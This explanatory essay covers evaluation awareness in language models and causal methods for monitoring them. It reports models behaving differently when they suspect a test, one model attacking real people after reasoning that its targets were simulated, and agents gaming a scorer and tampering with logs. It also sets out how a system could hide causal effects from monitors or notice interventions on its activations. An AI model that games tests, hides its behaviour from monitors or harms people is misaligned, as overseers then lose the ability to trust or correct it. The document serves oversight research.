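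Anthropic's own assessment was narrower. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activations reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or higher means the readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

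These two results are compatible. A transcript in which the model thought about a test and didn't act on the thought would count towards AISI's figure but score at most 5 on Anthropic's scale. The scenarios and methods also differed.

An evaluator's conclusions depend heavily on which figure is relevant. Suppose again that the failure rate outside tests is 5%. If the trigger had no effect in the 96% of runs where the model considered whether it was being tested, there would be a 67% chance of seeing no failures in 200 runs. If it had no effect only in the 43% where awareness shaped a choice, that chance would be 0.3%. Tests can therefore catch most failures even when the model suspects a test in most runs.

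However, the 43% is based on observation alone. The judge sees test-related activity and a choice, and decides that they are connected. Only an intervention can show that the model would have chosen differently without the awareness. cheema also points out that the share doesn't measure the direction or size of the effect, and that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of either. A model that refuses a request because it suspects a trap would score 6 or higher, and so would one that takes a risk because it thinks nothing is real.

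### Suspicion outside tests

Test results mislead an evaluator when how often the model suspects a test differs between tests and ordinary use. A model that suspects a test in every conversation behaves the same way in both settings. Its suspicion may affect its behaviour, but the test results still apply to ordinary use.

Suppose the model fails 5% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, it fails in 4% × 5% = 0.2% of them. If it never suspects a test in ordinary use, it fails there 5% of the time, so testing understates the failure rate by a factor of 25. If it suspects a test in 90% of ordinary conversations, it fails in 0.5% of them, and testing understates the rate by a factor of 2.5.

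A high rate of suspicion in tests is therefore hard to interpret without the rate in ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a benchmark that includes transcripts from both settings. It measures how reliably a model recognises tests and how recognisable each test is. Evaluators can use the second measure to decide which tests to replace first. The benchmark calibrates its probes separately for each model and tries to even out differences between transcripts generated by different models. Otherwise, if one model had written most of the test transcripts and another most of the ordinary ones, a probe could score well by recognising which model wrote a transcript.

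### Removing the awareness

An evaluator might discard every run in which the model noticed the test. This solves the problem if awareness is the only difference between those runs and the others, but it leaves few runs, about 20 of the 200 in the first example.

Discarding runs can also create a false effect, because recognition may be a collider. Suppose a model reasons carefully in half of its runs and fails in 2% of those and 10% of the others. This time the deadline has no effect on failures. It only makes the scenario look staged, which the model notices when it reasons carefully. If the evaluator discards the runs in which the model noticed, the remaining runs with a deadline are all careless, and 10% of them fail. The runs without a deadline are a mixture of both kinds and fail 6% of the time, so the deadline appears to cause failures.

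Changing the model's awareness of being tested avoids this problem, because the evaluator can compare the same tasks with and without it. *ai safety at the frontier* describes a 2025 experiment that did this by editing the written reasoning of OpenAI models trained against covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed signs of evaluation awareness from the reasoning, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such signs.

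These results are good evidence that written awareness affects behaviour, since adding it and removing it had opposite effects. They differ greatly from the deadline example, though, because covert actions remained common even when the model's reasoning mentioned a test, so awareness hid only part of the problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting the larger difference, an evaluator would need about 190 runs with awareness and 190 without. The smaller difference would require about 760 of each.

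The same training made o4-mini mention tests more often, in 5.5% of cases instead of 0.9%. The newsletter suggests that some of the apparent improvement may come from models recognising tests. Stated awareness alone probably can't explain much of it. If each additional mention lowered the chance of a covert action by the same 11 percentage points, an increase of 4.6 points in mentions would lower the average rate by about half a point. Unstated awareness could explain more, but it can't be measured by counting mentions.

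Editing the text may also leave an internal representation of the test in place. Anthropic has therefore used a method called steering, which changes the model's activations directly. Researchers find a direction in the activations that distinguishes tests from ordinary requests, then weaken the signal along it while the model works. Suppressing these signals made Claude Mythos Preview behave slightly worse. In Claude Opus 4.7, the same kind of intervention increased deception more than it had in earlier models.

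Steering has the weaknesses of other interventions on activations. It can push the model into states that no natural input produces, as Grant and colleagues found for patching, so worse behaviour might be a side effect. Steering by the same amount along an unrelated direction would provide a comparison. If suppressing the awareness doesn't change behaviour, the model may not depend on it, but steering may also have missed part of the signal, or later components may have made up for its loss.

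### When recognition makes no difference, or makes things worse

A sceptic could accept that models recognise tests but doubt that this matters. People who suspect that their work is being checked often do the same work anyway. Anthropic asks for this kind of consistency, which cheema calls evaluation invariance, in its published principles for Claude. Claude may say that it suspects a test, but it should behave "as if the consequences may be real". A model that did so perfectly would give valid results even if it recognised every test. The slight change in Mythos Preview suggests that a model can come fairly close.

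When awareness does change behaviour, the reason may be innocent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much better than earlier models at recognising tests, and it behaved better when it suspected one. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic's researchers concluded this was not malicious, and compared it to people who behave better when they think someone cares. The reason matters for deciding whether a model is scheming, but in either case the test underestimates the failure rate in ordinary use.

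XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. Either could produce a better score, so it would be more informative to measure how the improvement changes when the models' awareness of being tested is suppressed.

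Models can also behave worse when they recognise a test. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the situation in simulation. The model frequently used invalid arguments to conclude that its targets were simulated.

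Järviniemi and colleagues also found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. This makes it doubtful that believing in a test caused the attack. The model's talk of simulation may have been a justification for something it would have done anyway. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

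If awareness of being tested improves a model's behaviour in some scenarios and worsens it in others, the two effects can again cancel out in the experiments meant to measure them. Suppose that suppressing awareness raises the failure rate from 4% to 8% in half of the scenarios and lowers it from 8% to 4% in the other half. The average is 6% with and without suppression, so a report that gave only the average would make the model look unaffected by awareness. Reporting each type of scenario separately would show both effects.

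### More realistic tests

Testing how a language model behaves in real work requires a task that it can't tell from real work. AISI extended Petri, Anthropic's open-source framework for alignment tests, to simulate a coding agent at work inside an AI company. In the simulation, models considered the possibility of a test much less often than in standard Petri. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared transcripts from the two and judged the ones from the simulation to be less like a test 74% of the time.

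AISI also checked whether models could distinguish its simulated transcripts from records of real coding work by its own staff. This is a stricter comparison, because a test can be more realistic than its predecessor and still be easy to recognise.

Evaluators who measure behaviour in ordinary use don't have to imitate it. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) lists monitoring of internal use among OpenAI's checks, alongside conventional tests. But triggers may be rare in ordinary use, and they aren't assigned at random. If one conversation in 1,000 contains the trigger, an evaluator needs about 200,000 conversations to get 200 with it. If tight deadlines mostly come with difficult tasks, a higher failure rate under tight deadlines may reflect the difficulty. Ordinary use can therefore reveal that a model fails more often than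 the tests suggested, but a realistic experiment is better for finding out why.

### Agents that studied how a test was scored

Recognising a test is different from trying to influence its result. An incident in July 2026 provides evidence that AI agents will work hard to influence a result. OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the incident with the research organisation Redwood Research.

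Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarises activity involving about 1,200 agents, each in a separate environment. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents were not supposed to communicate, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the scoring worked.

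That motive is relevant to causal monitoring, because a coordinator must know which quantity an evaluator measures to make a dependence in that quantity disappear. But the agents wanted a better result on the task. Greenblatt describes efforts over several days to get the scorer to accept cheats, including attempts to tamper with logs. Altering a log corrupts the data, as withholding records does, and an independent record of events would expose the change.

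The scale of the incident is also weak evidence of how well AI systems could conceal such an effort. The agents left a long trail of messages, and investigators reconstructed much of what they did.

### Whether any AI has engineered an independence

There is strong evidence that models consider whether they are being tested, and experimental evidence that this sometimes changes their behaviour, by an amount that varies between models. Deliberately defeating a causal test would go further, because the AI system would have to adjust its own behaviour or activations to remove a statistical dependence that it expected an evaluator to look for. None of the evidence above shows this happening.

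There are theoretical reasons to expect a model to have an incentive to mislead monitoring. Ward, Everitt and colleagues analyse such incentives with causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs that also mark an agent's decisions and rewards. In these diagrams, an agent can have an incentive to control a variable that lies on a path from its decision to its reward. Suppose people give a model feedback based partly on an interpretation of its internal activations. The interpretation then lies on a path from the activations to the feedback. If the activations count as a decision, the model has an incentive to mislead whoever interprets them.

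Ward and colleagues justify calling activations a decision by asking what would change if people gave feedback differently. Training would then produce different weights, and so different activations, but the way activations produce behaviour would stay the same. On this account, the adaptation happens through training, and the finished model doesn't need a plan to deceive. The training loop resembles the integrating controller, which could hold a variable steady without information about what disturbed it.

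An overseer can therefore ask whether the results of a causal test affect training or the choice of which model to release. If they do, a later null result is weaker evidence, because training or selection may have removed the dependence that the test measures and left the influence in another form. If they don't, training can't have adapted the model to that particular test, although it may have adapted it to a similar one.

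The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none exists, since a successful one would look like any other null result. Still, a model would usually have easier ways to pass a test than balancing its causal paths. A model that recognises the test can hide the effect of the deadline just by doing the work properly while the test lasts, whereas hiding it by cancellation would require the model to measure its own causal paths and match them closely.

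Cancellation would also require the model to give up more than behaving differently in tests would. If the deadline's effects on false reports cancel in all of the model's work, deadlines no longer change how often it makes false reports. A model that behaves differently in tests gives up this overall effect only in situations it identifies as tests. Cancellation could still be useful to a model if the hidden influence served some other purpose, such as affecting an intermediate step that nobody measures.

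## Interventions on several variables at once

An evaluator who can intervene on the intermediate steps can often detect effects that cancellation hides. In the three-variable example, forcing X1 alone leaves X3 unchanged on average, but forcing X1 while holding X2 fixed reveals the direct effect of −0.4. Mazaheri and colleagues use this idea in a general method for recovering a causal graph from interventions alone. The method works even when paths cancel, but it requires a separate assumption.

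### Effects that arrive by one path

Mazaheri and colleagues call B a "most immediate child" of A if the arrow A → B is the only directed path from A to B, where a directed path follows the arrows forwards. X2 is a most immediate child of X1, but X3 is not, because X1 also reaches X3 through X2. A hard intervention on X2 cuts the arrow from X1 to X2, so X3 becomes a most immediate child of X1 while the intervention lasts.

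They assume intervention-immediacy faithfulness, which means that forcing a variable always changes the distribution of its most immediate children. This must hold both in the untouched system and while the evaluator forces any set of other variables. The effects of two paths may cancel, but a single arrow acting alone must have a visible effect.

Any variable that affects something has at least one most immediate child. Among the variables it directly influences, the first in causal order is always such a child, because a second path to it would have to pass through an earlier one.

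In a linear system whose noise terms have variance 1, the assumption holds at strength λ exactly when every arrow is at least λ in absolute value. This is much easier to satisfy than λ-strong faithfulness. Of the sparse ten-variable systems that Uhler and colleagues simulated, about 90% failed λ-strong faithfulness at λ = 0.01. With the same uniform strengths, only about 10% of such systems would contain an arrow weaker than 0.01 and so fail the assumption here. The comparison is rough, because λ is a correlation in λ-strong faithfulness and a path strength in this assumption. Uhler and colleagues found that excluding weak arrows hardly reduced failures in graphs with parallel routes, whereas here it removes all of them.

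### Proposing links and then removing them

The algorithm first forces each variable in turn and records what changes. In the example, forcing X1 changes X2, forcing X2 changes X3, and forcing X3 changes nothing else. This gives the arrows X1 → X2 and X2 → X3.

It then draws an arrow from each variable to every variable reachable from it along the arrows found so far. This adds X1 → X3, the link the cancellation had hidden. If the assumption holds, the candidate graph now contains every true arrow, along with some false ones.

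The last step removes the false arrows. For each candidate arrow, the evaluator forces the target's other candidate causes to fixed values and checks whether forcing the remaining cause still changes the target. With X2 held fixed, X3 changes by −0.4 per unit of X1, so the algorithm keeps the arrow from X1 to X3. If X1 had affected X3 only through X2, X3 would not have changed, and the algorithm would have deleted the arrow.

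For n variables, this takes n single interventions and at most n(n − 1)/2 checks, or 55 in total for ten variables. Each check also needs a baseline in which the evaluator forces only the other causes. Finding the directions of links that are already known can take far fewer experiments. *Learning Causal Graphs with Small Interventions* (2015) proves that if all n variables are directly linked to one another, an experimenter who can force k at a time needs at least n/(2k) experiments. For 100 variables and five at a time, that minimum is ten. Mazaheri and colleagues need more because they don't rely on independence tests to find which variables are linked.

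### When the evaluator can force only a few variables

To check for an arrow between two variables, the evaluator only has to force enough variables to break every indirect path between them. Let κ be the largest number of separate directed paths between any two variables that have no direct arrow between them. Forcing κ variables is enough to break those paths, and the evaluator also forces the cause under test, for a total of κ + 1. Using interventions on up to κ + 1 variables, the method recovers the whole graph, and the number of interventions is still on the order of n².

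κ can be large. In the graph where one source feeds eight intermediate variables that all feed one final variable, κ is 8, so the evaluator may have to force nine of the ten variables at once. Uhler and colleagues found that this shape was especially prone to near-cancellation, and it is also expensive to test.

If the evaluator can force at most k variables at once, the method keeps a false arrow between two variables wherever blocking every indirect path between them would take k or more others. With one variable at a time, it can't distinguish the chain A → B → C from the same chain with an extra arrow A → C. Forcing A and B together would distinguish them, as would an ordinary test of whether A and C are independent given B. As long as the assumption holds and the tests are accurate, the method may report an indirect influence as direct, but it never omits a real arrow. For a monitor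 who wants to clear a component of involvement, a false arrow is a safer error than a missing one.

Joint interventions are unnecessary if every relation is linear. In *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures*, Eberhardt (2013) explains how to infer the direct effect from single interventions. Forcing X1 changes X2 by 0.8 per unit, and forcing X2 changes X3 by 0.5, so the indirect route should contribute 0.4. Forcing X1 has no effect on X3, so the direct effect must be −0.4. Eberhardt, Hoyer and Scheines (2010) showed that single interventions also suffice in linear systems with hidden common causes and feedback, without assuming faithfulness. In a nonlinear system, such as a neural network, multiplying effects can give the wrong answer.

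In a language model's causal graph, nearly every possible forward arrow exists because components share a running total, so analysts mostly want to know how strong each arrow is. The same joint intervention measures this if it holds the intermediate activation, X2, fixed. Steering, such as adding 1 to X2, is not enough, because X2 still responds to X1 and the two paths still cancel.

### Simulations with weak arrows

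Mazaheri and colleagues tested the method on 30 random graphs with ten variables and about 25 arrows each. They drew 1,000 samples without intervention and 1,000 for each intervention. An intervention reset a variable to values centred on δ, measured in standard deviations of the noise, and a t-test checked whether the averages of other variables had moved. They then counted how many arrows they would have to add, delete or reverse in the method's graph to match the true one.

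They compared it with two other methods that use independence tests. One runs the PC algorithm and then uses the interventions to find the arrows' directions. The other, IGSP, analyses observational and interventional data together. With path strengths between −1 and 1 and δ = 1, all the methods made similar numbers of errors. Stronger interventions favoured the new method. At δ = 5, it beat both alternatives once it could force two variables at a time, and at δ = 10, with no limit on how many it could force, it made only about four errors. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the new method could request extra joint experiments that the others did not receive.

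The most striking results come from a test with path strengths between −0.1 and 0.1, where the two alternatives made about 15 to 19 errors at every δ, while the new method made about six at δ = 5 and four or five at δ = 10. This seems to be mainly a test of weak arrows, although Mazaheri and colleagues present it as a test of path cancellation. A two-step path in these systems has a strength of at most 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so it could cancel only a very weak direct arrow.

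Sample sizes probably explain most of the gap. An arrow of strength 0.05 produces a correlation of about 0.05, which takes some 3,100 samples to detect. If the evaluator pushes the cause by δ = 5, the effect variable moves by 0.25, which takes about 250 samples per condition to detect. At δ = 1, the evaluator would need about 6,300 per condition. The simulation supports using strong interventions, but it doesn't show how well the method handles strong paths that someone has arranged to cancel. The theorem provides the evidence for that case.

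In a language model, pushes this strong carry the same risk as patching, because they take activations well outside their natural range.

After the interventions, the researchers sometimes used independence tests to remove further arrows. They tested each arrow while controlling statistically for all of the target's other predecessors, which leaves only the direct effect, so cancelling paths do not distort the test. With interventions on two variables at a time, adding these tests led to about half as many errors as either alternative when path strengths could reach at least 0.5 and δ was at least 5. The PC-based method did better when both the arrows and the interventions were weak.

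### A single arrow that seems to do nothing

The one-time pad violates even this weaker assumption. The message M reaches the published bit C only by a direct arrow, so C is a most immediate child of M. The definition allows the set of other forced variables to be empty, so the assumption requires that forcing M alone change the distribution of C. But if the key K is fair, forcing M alone leaves that distribution unchanged.

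The algorithm fails on this system even if the evaluator can observe and force all three bits. If the messages are evenly split between 0 and 1, forcing any one bit doesn't change how often either of the others is 1, so the first step proposes no arrows. The last step only checks arrows that the first two proposed, so the algorithm never forces M and K together. If 80% of messages are 1, forcing K to 1 lowers the chance that C is 1 from 50% to 20%, and the algorithm finds K → C. It still misses M → C, the arrow that matters most to a monitor.

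An evaluator could avoid this by testing every possible arrow while holding all other variables fixed, whether or not a single intervention has suggested that arrow. This follows the philosopher James Woodward's definition of a direct cause, which Eberhardt examines in *Direct Cause*. Under this definition, X is a direct cause of Z if some intervention on X changes Z while other interventions hold every other variable in the set at some value.

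The value chosen for an intervention can hide another variable's effect. In one of Woodward's examples, the amount of fuel in a car makes no difference to whether it starts if the battery is dead. Mazaheri and colleagues allow only one intervention per variable, so an evaluator whose only intervention on the battery was to drain it would never find the effect of fuel. Trying several values, as in the graded interventions on language-model components, reduces this risk.

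### Hidden causes and feedback

The method also assumes that the evaluator has measured every common cause. Eberhardt constructs a system in which hidden causes conceal an arrow from every possible experiment on the observed variables. X influences Z directly and through Y, and all three can be only 0 or 1. The direct arrow matters only when X, Y and a hidden variable U are all 1. In that case, it lowers the chance that Z is 1 from 80% to 65% if a second hidden variable, V, is 1, and raises it to 90% if V is 0. V is 1 in 40% of cases, so the average effect is

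0.4 × (−15) + 0.6 × 10 = 0 percentage points

V plays the same role as the key in the one-time pad. Forcing X and Y together does not reveal the arrow, because V still varies. Eberhardt shows that this balance has measure zero, but this is reassuring only if nothing sets the strengths to achieve it.

Hidden common causes make experiments harder even when ordinary faithfulness holds. Eberhardt shows that, without further assumptions, an experimenter with N observed variables may need at least one experiment that intervenes on N − 1 of them at once. An auditor of a large model could rarely do that for every component.

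Feedback causes a different problem. With a good thermostat, the weather has no visible effect on the settled temperature, even though the weather acts by only one path. Forcing the heating changes the temperature, and forcing the temperature changes the heating, so the algorithm has arrows in both directions and no causal order to follow in its checks. Other methods can handle some loops. *Near-Optimal Experiment Design in Linear non-Gaussian Cyclic Models* (2025) gives a lower bound on the number of interventions needed to break every loop, equal to the smallest number of variables whose removal would leave no loops. In simulations, its method of choosing interventions came close to that bound.

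### Drawing the tests at random

If a coordinator knows that the evaluator will only ever force X1 alone, it has to satisfy one equation, c + ab = 0. If the evaluator may also hold X2 fixed, the direct effect c must be zero, so ab must also be zero. The coordinator can therefore pass both tests only if X1 has no direct or indirect effect.

Suppose a variable influences an outcome directly and through ten separate intermediate variables, and all the effects are linear. In each test, the evaluator forces the first variable and tosses a coin for each intermediate one to decide whether to hold it fixed, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible tests. Each test has a partner that differs only in whether it blocks the strongest indirect route. If that route has strength s, the effects in the two tests differ by s, so at least one of them must be s/2 or more in absolute value. At least half of all the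 possible tests will therefore show an effect at least half as strong as the strongest indirect route, however the coordinator has set the other strengths.

With enough samples in each test, the chance that ten randomly drawn tests all miss an effect of that size is at most 1 in 1,024. The evaluator must draw the tests after the system is fixed. If the ten tests are announced in advance, the coordinator has ten equations in eleven unknown strengths, and these equations always have a solution in which some strengths are not zero.

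Random draws work less well when variables act only in combination. If an output bit combined a message with ten fair coins by exclusive-or, the message would show an effect only when the evaluator held all ten coins fixed, which random draws would do in only one test in 1,024. The evaluator should therefore always include the test that holds everything else fixed.

*Causal Discovery as a Game* (Eberhardt, 2010) treats the choice of experiments as a game between a scientist and Nature, which tries to hide the causal structure for as long as possible. In a more recent version, *Adversarial Causal Intervention Falsification* (Eslami, 2026), one player proposes a causal model and the other picks interventions to refute it. A random mix of interventions is useful when no single experiment can rule out all the plausible wrong models. Eslami also proves that the tests can at best narrow the candidates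 to those that agree with the true model on every allowed intervention.

In Eslami's practical method, the next intervention is the one for which the remaining models' predictions differ most. This can reduce the number of experiments needed when the system under study is passive. But a strategic system could predict the next test if it knew the rule and the earlier results.

### Systems that notice an intervention

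Choosing interventions at random keeps the system from predicting which one is coming, but the system could still recognise an intervention under way and change its path strengths until the intervention ended. Suppose it noticed 90% of the joint interventions on X1 and X2 and switched off the direct effect each time. The average effect on X3 would shrink from −0.4 to −0.04 per unit, and the evaluator would need about 100 times as many samples. Drawing from more kinds of test would not help if the system noticed all of them equally often.

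This breaks another condition of Mazaheri and colleagues' method, which is that an intervention changes only the mechanisms of the variables it forces. An evaluator can sometimes detect the violation. If forcing X3 appeared to change X1, which comes before it in the supposed causal order, the evaluator would know that the system had responded to the test or that the order was wrong.

Language models can sometimes tell that someone has altered their activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that added a pattern representing a concept, such as algorithms, to the activations of Claude models. The models sometimes reported an injected thought. Detection was unreliable and depended on the strength of the injection. If the injection was too strong, the concept took over the model's answer.

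A model may also detect an intervention without reporting it. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model normally denied that anyone had injected a concept, although its internal activations showed clear signs of detection. When the researchers gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. An evaluator who relied on the model's default reports would have missed most of this ability. *Steering Awareness* (2025) reports that much smaller models can learn to detect such interventions through training.

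Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that models recognise interventions as such. They added a condition in which an unusual prompt, rather than an intervention on the model's activations, pushed it towards a concept. Four open models often mistook these prompts for injections, even when told to distinguish the two. This suggests that the models detect something unusual, but not specifically that someone has altered their activations.

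This distinction is only slightly reassuring for causal monitoring, because a model could behave differently after sensing only that something is unusual. However, the result suggests a useful control, which is to compare the intervention with an equally unusual prompt. If behaviour changes in the same way both times, the model may be reacting to the disturbance, and the evaluator should not attribute the change to the component under test. These experiments measured whether models noticed a change, not whether they altered their behaviour to hide a causal effect.

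### Certified averages

Even when a system does not react to tests, an evaluator can draw too strong a conclusion by checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they look good. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides a statistical guarantee that holds however often the evaluator checks. The evaluator first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers, how often each will occur, and how to score each test between 0 and 1. The method then gives an interval that contains the true average score with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

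An evaluator who checks the results repeatedly and may stop at any time needs a wider interval. After 1,000 tests, a simple 95% interval is the measured average ± 0.043 if the evaluator planned in advance to stop there. The simplest version that allows stopping at any time is ± 0.095. A tighter version is based on an imaginary gambler who bets against each possible value of the average as results come in. A value is ruled out once the gambler's money from betting against it has grown twentyfold. If the value were correct, this would happen at most 5% of the time, however long the betting continued. In simulations where the evaluator checked after every ten tests and tried to stop at a misleading moment, this version's 95% intervals contained the true average 96.6% of the time.

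The evaluator can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to expose a failure, as long as the evaluator reweights each result. For example, suppose an intervention makes up 1% of the declared mix but 30.7% of the tests run. Each of its results then counts for 0.01/0.307, or about 3%, of a normal result. In Asiaee's experiments, this sampling was more useful for finding failures than for certifying good performance.

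The guarantee applies only to the declared mix of interventions. Asiaee tested simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits. Each version kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each test replaced some of those units' activations with values from another image, then checked whether the simplified version gave the same answer as the original. The table shows how often the two agreed, and how many tests it took to certify agreement of at least 90% when each unit had a 10% chance of replacement.

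| How the researcher simplified the network | Agreement, 10% chance of replacement | Agreement, 50% chance | Tests to certify, simple version | Tests to certify, betting version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the units that vary most | 99.0% | 68.9% | 1,141 | 64 |
| Merging units by a learned rule | 98.4% | 55.9% | 1,219 | 93 |
| Keeping units at random | 95.4% | 52.1% | 3,549 | 249 |

All three versions pass at the milder setting and fail at the harsher one, so a certificate that omitted the chance of replacement would be nearly meaningless.

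A precise average can also describe a mechanism that the model does not use. On the drink-giving sentences, Asiaee changed the prompt and then restored the activations of 3 to 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small. This recovered about 96% to 97% of the original margin on average, and the betting version needed only 102 to 118 tests to certify a recovery of at least 90%. The betting version could certify the effect of a misleading direction just as precisely. Asiaee acknowledges that the method makes an estimate reliable without showing that the explanation behind it is correct.

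The same caution applies to searches for groups of components. *Specialist Mediators* (2026) cites Asiaee's method and checks whether its rankings stay stable across samples, prompts and scoring methods. In tests with a known answer, building a group one component at a time did as well as trying every group of the same size. But this kind of search could miss two components that have an effect only together, because adding either one alone would bring no improvement.

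A small average effect can also hide large individual effects. Yang, Xiao and Mazaheri (2026), in *Masking Causality and Conditional Dependence*, show that requiring a zero average effect can leave large opposite effects in different subgroups. Averaging over interventions can hide an effect too, if few of the tests detect it. Suppose that an evaluator of the three-variable system forces X1 alone in 99% of tests and also holds X2 fixed in the other 1%. The effect sizes are 0 and 0.4, so their average is 0.004. A certificate that the average effect is below 0.05 would be correct, even though the effect in the joint tests is eight times that limit. The evaluator should therefore certify each type of intervention separately. With four types, using a 98.75% confidence interval for each gives at least 95% confidence that all four are right.
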